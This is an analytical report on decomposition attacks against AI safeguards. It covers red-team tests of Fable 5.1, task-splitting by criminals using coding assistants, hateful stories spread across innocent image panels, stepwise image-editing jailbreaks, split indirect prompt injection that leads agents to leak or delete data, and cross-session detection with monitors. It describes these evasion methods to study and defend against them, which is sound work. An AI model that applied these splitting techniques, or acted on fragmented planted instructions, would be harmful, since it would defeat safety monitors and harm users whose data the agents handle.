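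In a separate test, outside companies attacked Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without telling the model the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

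Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers succeeded only with help from a second, less capable model. In three of these, the second model assembled the attack from harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some components in separate conversations and ran a script that combined them, while the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

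This is sub-question decomposition, and it evades an exchange classifier because no single conversation contains the whole task, as Glukhov and colleagues described. The fourth session comes closest to a jigsaw attack, because Fable 5.1 itself ran the script that joined the pieces. Even in that session, the model could not have reassembled a forbidden question from the conversation.

Anthropic doesn't consider these results serious failures, because it expects that weaker models could do comparable work unaided. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, a method that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools starts at the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but applying it here depends on the untested expectation about weaker models. Giving the second model the same tasks without material from Fable 5.1,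 the stronger model, would show whether that material made a difference.

Two other outside tests produced fewer concerning results. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use. The system card doesn't report how many of these attempts split a request across turns.

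Criminals already split up harmful tasks in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports on prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos recovered from attackers' computers. The attackers used several companies' coding assistants and split projects across sessions and files until no single request looked harmful. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs, and the assistants' safeguards gave little protection.

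## Trials with image generators and tool-using agents

In the trials so far, a user typed pieces of text into one chat. With image generators that keep track of a conversation, a user can also split a hateful story into a series of ordinary pictures. Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and shared files, also read text that the user didn't write. Judging the conversation as a whole works well on the picture stories, but text planted by someone else requires a different kind of monitor. Judging each conversation as a whole is also not enough when the pieces are in separate sessions.

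### Hateful stories in harmless panels

In a Nazi children's book from 1936, one picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a Jewish lawyer, and a later one shows the couple poor and the lawyer rich. Only the two pictures together convey the antisemitic claim.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current image generators would produce stories of this kind. The researchers took 55 hateful stories from an online forum and turned each into two to five picture requests, none of them openly hateful. They wrote the requests in English and Chinese, asked for three visual styles, and ran every version three times on each of five models from Google and OpenAI, for 990 sessions per model. Human annotators judged the completed stories. The last column of the table combines the other two.

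| Model | Sessions that produced every picture | Completed stories judged hateful | Hateful stories as a share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 97.8% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 94.4% | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 95.5% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 94.9% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT Image 2 | 93.8% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

The two lower rates reflect poor Chinese lettering rather than better safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 completed hateful stories 96.9% and 99.0% of the time in English, but 64.3% and 66.1% of the time in Chinese, where they often garbled the lettering that carried the meaning. Their successors write Chinese properly and so lost this accidental protection, much as text models lose a similar protection when they get better at joining fragments.

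These stories differ from a jigsaw attack because the viewer, rather than the model, puts the pieces together. A safeguard that checks each request and picture separately can classify every one correctly and still miss the story. But all the requests are in one conversation, so a filter that checks the whole conversation has the information needed to detect it.

### What the detectors caught

For each hateful story, Leng and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart with the same setting and similar characters. They gave existing detectors the finished panels, either in order or pasted into one image. The best detector, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught about two thirds of the hateful stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about half, and dedicated safety tools caught between 0% and 34.9%.

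The detectors in this test often missed the meaning of the story even though they received all the panels together. So the explanation from Leng and colleagues, that the tools assess each image independently, can't be complete.

The researchers then used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a conversation-level monitor. Before the generator made each new picture, the monitor read all the user's requests so far and could end the session. In one version, the user supplied the first picture, and the monitor examined that too.

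| What the same model judged | Hateful stories caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished panels in order | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Finished panels in order, after describing them | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Panels pasted into one image | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Panels pasted into one image, after describing them | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| All requests so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |
| The user's first picture and all requests so far | 92.6% | 0.0% |

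The model judged the requests far better than the pictures, probably because the requests state in words what a viewer has to infer from the pictures. Having the model describe the pictures before judging them narrowed the gap. This gives some support to restating a question that was split across turns before filtering it.

The 97.3% comes from a test on only 110 hateful and 110 harmless sequences. The monitor missed three of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones, and with so small a sample the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. It's also unclear how much the monitor needed the earlier requests, because in some stories the last request contains a remark that sounds suspicious on its own. Running the same monitor on only the newest request would show how often that request was enough.

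The monitor stops the session before the generator makes the picture that completes the story, so the user is left with a few harmless panels. Only the company running the generator can do this. A social network that receives the finished story without the requests would have to judge it from the pictures alone, for which the results were weaker.

### Editing one image in steps

In an earlier attack on image generators, the user asked for changes to a single picture over several messages until it showed something the generator would have refused to draw. In most test cases the picture was a written slogan, which the user completed or altered by editing words or letters. This attack is closer to a jigsaw attack than the panel stories are, because the pieces end up together in one forbidden output.

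In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 150 requests that four services had all refused and turned them into 1,070 editing sequences. Human judges counted 27.6% of the sequences as successful on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5, 54.8% on GPT-4V and 62.3% on GPT-4o.

The paper also reports success per request, which ranged from 60% to 86% on a sample of 50 requests, compared with at most 14% for several simple jailbreaks. This comparison favors the editing attack, which had about seven sequences per request on average, while each of the other jailbreaks apparently had one prompt. Comparing success per sequence is fairer, and the editing attack still has the highest rate on all four services.

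Wang and colleagues then tried a defence on 40 sequences that had jailbroken every model. When they asked the model to describe the picture before making it, GPT-4o still completed all 40 sequences and GPT-4V nearly all of them, while the two Gemini models resisted about half. When they asked the model to decide whether the picture was safe, all four models resisted at least 90% of the sequences. Asking for both raised average resistance to 97%.

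In the jigsaw trial, which used text, GPT-4o refused more often when it could write out the joined question. Here, a description alone made no difference, and the model needed an explicit instruction to judge the danger. A model instructed to look for danger before every picture may also refuse harmless edits, but the trial didn't measure this.

### When the user is the victim

Someone who can't talk to an agent directly can still leave instructions where the agent will read them, for example in an email or a shared document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When the user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's messages, the agent finds the planted text and acts on it.

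Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested whether an attack still works when no single piece of planted text contains the whole instruction. The agents used email, GitHub (a service for sharing program code) or Slack (a workplace chat program). The researchers tested each of seven models on 81 combinations of an ordinary user task and an attacker aim, such as leaking or deleting data. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the unauthorised action.

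The table shows the share of combinations in which the attack succeeded. In the last two columns, the pieces arrived in separate tool outputs, surrounded by a smaller or larger amount of unrelated text.

| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces in one place | Separate outputs, less text | Separate outputs, more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
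| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 47.6% |

Success rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%, so the averages of 40.7% and 47.6% are a poor guide to any particular model. They also aren't rates per attempt, because an automated search could run the agent up to 129 times for each combination, revising the planted text after each round. Attacks that kept the instruction whole used a similar search, so the first two columns are reasonably comparable, but a real attacker without a copy of the agent to practise on would do worse. An earlier method that split the instruction but didn't adapt it succeeded only 5.1% of the time.

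The agents seem to have joined the pieces. Lee and colleagues took successful attacks that had the pieces in one place and removed all the pieces, leaving only the instruction to combine them. None of the attacks then worked. With one piece left in, the success rate was between 0% and 29.3%, depending on the model and the tools. Under these attacks the agents still completed the user's own task about half the time, so a victim might not notice anything wrong.

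Several defences against jigsaw attacks assume that the user is the attacker, so they fail when someone else supplies the pieces. A filter that reads only the user's messages will find nothing harmful, and closing the user's account would punish the victim. Restating the joined request may not help much either. A filter that judges only the wording would pass "Send the report to this address", because that is a reasonable request when it comes from the user. Here it is harmful because a stranger wrote it, so the safeguard has to track where each piece came from or check whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for.

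Lee and colleagues didn't test any defences. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on whole injected instructions and on harmful tasks that a user had split into sub-requests. Both monitors below read the entire conversation. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor judged | Tasks split by the user | Planted instructions |
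|---|---|---|
| The combined intent of the requests | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

Judging the agent's actions worked almost as well on split tasks and much better on planted instructions. The 0.521 partly reflects how the researchers defined a harmless conversation. Their harmless examples contained the same planted text, but the agent ignored it, so a monitor that reacted to the text itself would flag those conversations too. Some operators would want to know about a failed attack, but a monitor that can't detect whether the agent obeyed is a poor basis for deciding when to stop it. No one has tested whether judging actions works as well when the planted instruction is split into pieces.

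### When no conversation contains the whole task

An attacker can also divide a task among separate sessions and combine the results privately. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the same sub-tasks from two harmful projects in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the sub-tasks were in one message, 26% when they were spread over one chat, and 37.4% when each had its own session. A detector that checked each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks in their test set, while one that added up what each user had obtained caught 75.0%.

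In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) based a larger test on 24 real cyber campaigns, though the attackers' use of a language model is unconfirmed in six of them. They divided each campaign into requests that share no conversation history and reworded these until a judge reading one request at a time let them through. They then trained seven detectors on records of the agents' tool use, connecting events through shared sessions, files and web addresses. The detectors' overall F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96.

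Those scores probably overstate how well linking would work in practice. The attack records came from agents running in a test environment, while a language model wrote the harmless records, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell real records from invented ones. Scores were also much lower for individual campaigns, because attack events were rarer. In the campaign where they were rarest, the best detector's F1 was 0.063. If it caught every attack event, only about 3% of its flags would have been correct.

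Files can carry a task from one session to another without the attacker having to copy anything. One agent might save a harmless-looking file, and days later another agent with no memory of the first might email it to a list of contacts as part of a routine job. The monitor that approves this last step has no record of who created the file or why. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that attacks of this kind succeeded between 20.1% and 76.3% of the time on six models.

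When GPT-4o-mini was given the requests from all the sessions to monitor, it flagged only 26.4% of the divided attacks if harmless requests came in between, compared with 60.4% of Crescendo conversations. A stronger monitor might do better, but it would still have to pick out the few requests that belong together.

### What linking sessions would require

To link sessions, a provider has to keep some record of them and be able to tell which ones belong to the same person. An account name is the obvious identifier, but an attacker can open several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses, which are harder to change but reveal more about everyone else. Even these can group people wrongly. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that keeping a separate record for each account can split up a group of attackers,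 while a shared record can merge unrelated users. No provider's records would cover the part of a task that an attacker does with another company's model.

Isak and Dressman's detector keeps a checklist for each user, showing which components of known attacks the model has supplied, rather than a full transcript. This is much less intrusive than storing every conversation, although software still has to read each session to fill in the list. Entries in the checklist never expire under this design, so someone who asks for several of the components over the years, each for an innocent reason, could eventually set off the detector.

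Lin and colleagues propose labelling files instead of tracking people. Each label would record the session that created the file, the request behind it and the role of the agent that wrote it. A monitor could check the label before another agent used the file. They haven't measured how much storage the labels would need or the false-positive rate. The labels could expose an employee's requests to whoever runs the monitor, or to colleagues who open the file, unless the system restricts who can read the labels.

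Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users and warn about false alarms. In their tests, on most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the harmful request as soon as it arose. If a provider links sessions, a false alarm could carry over into the user's later conversations.
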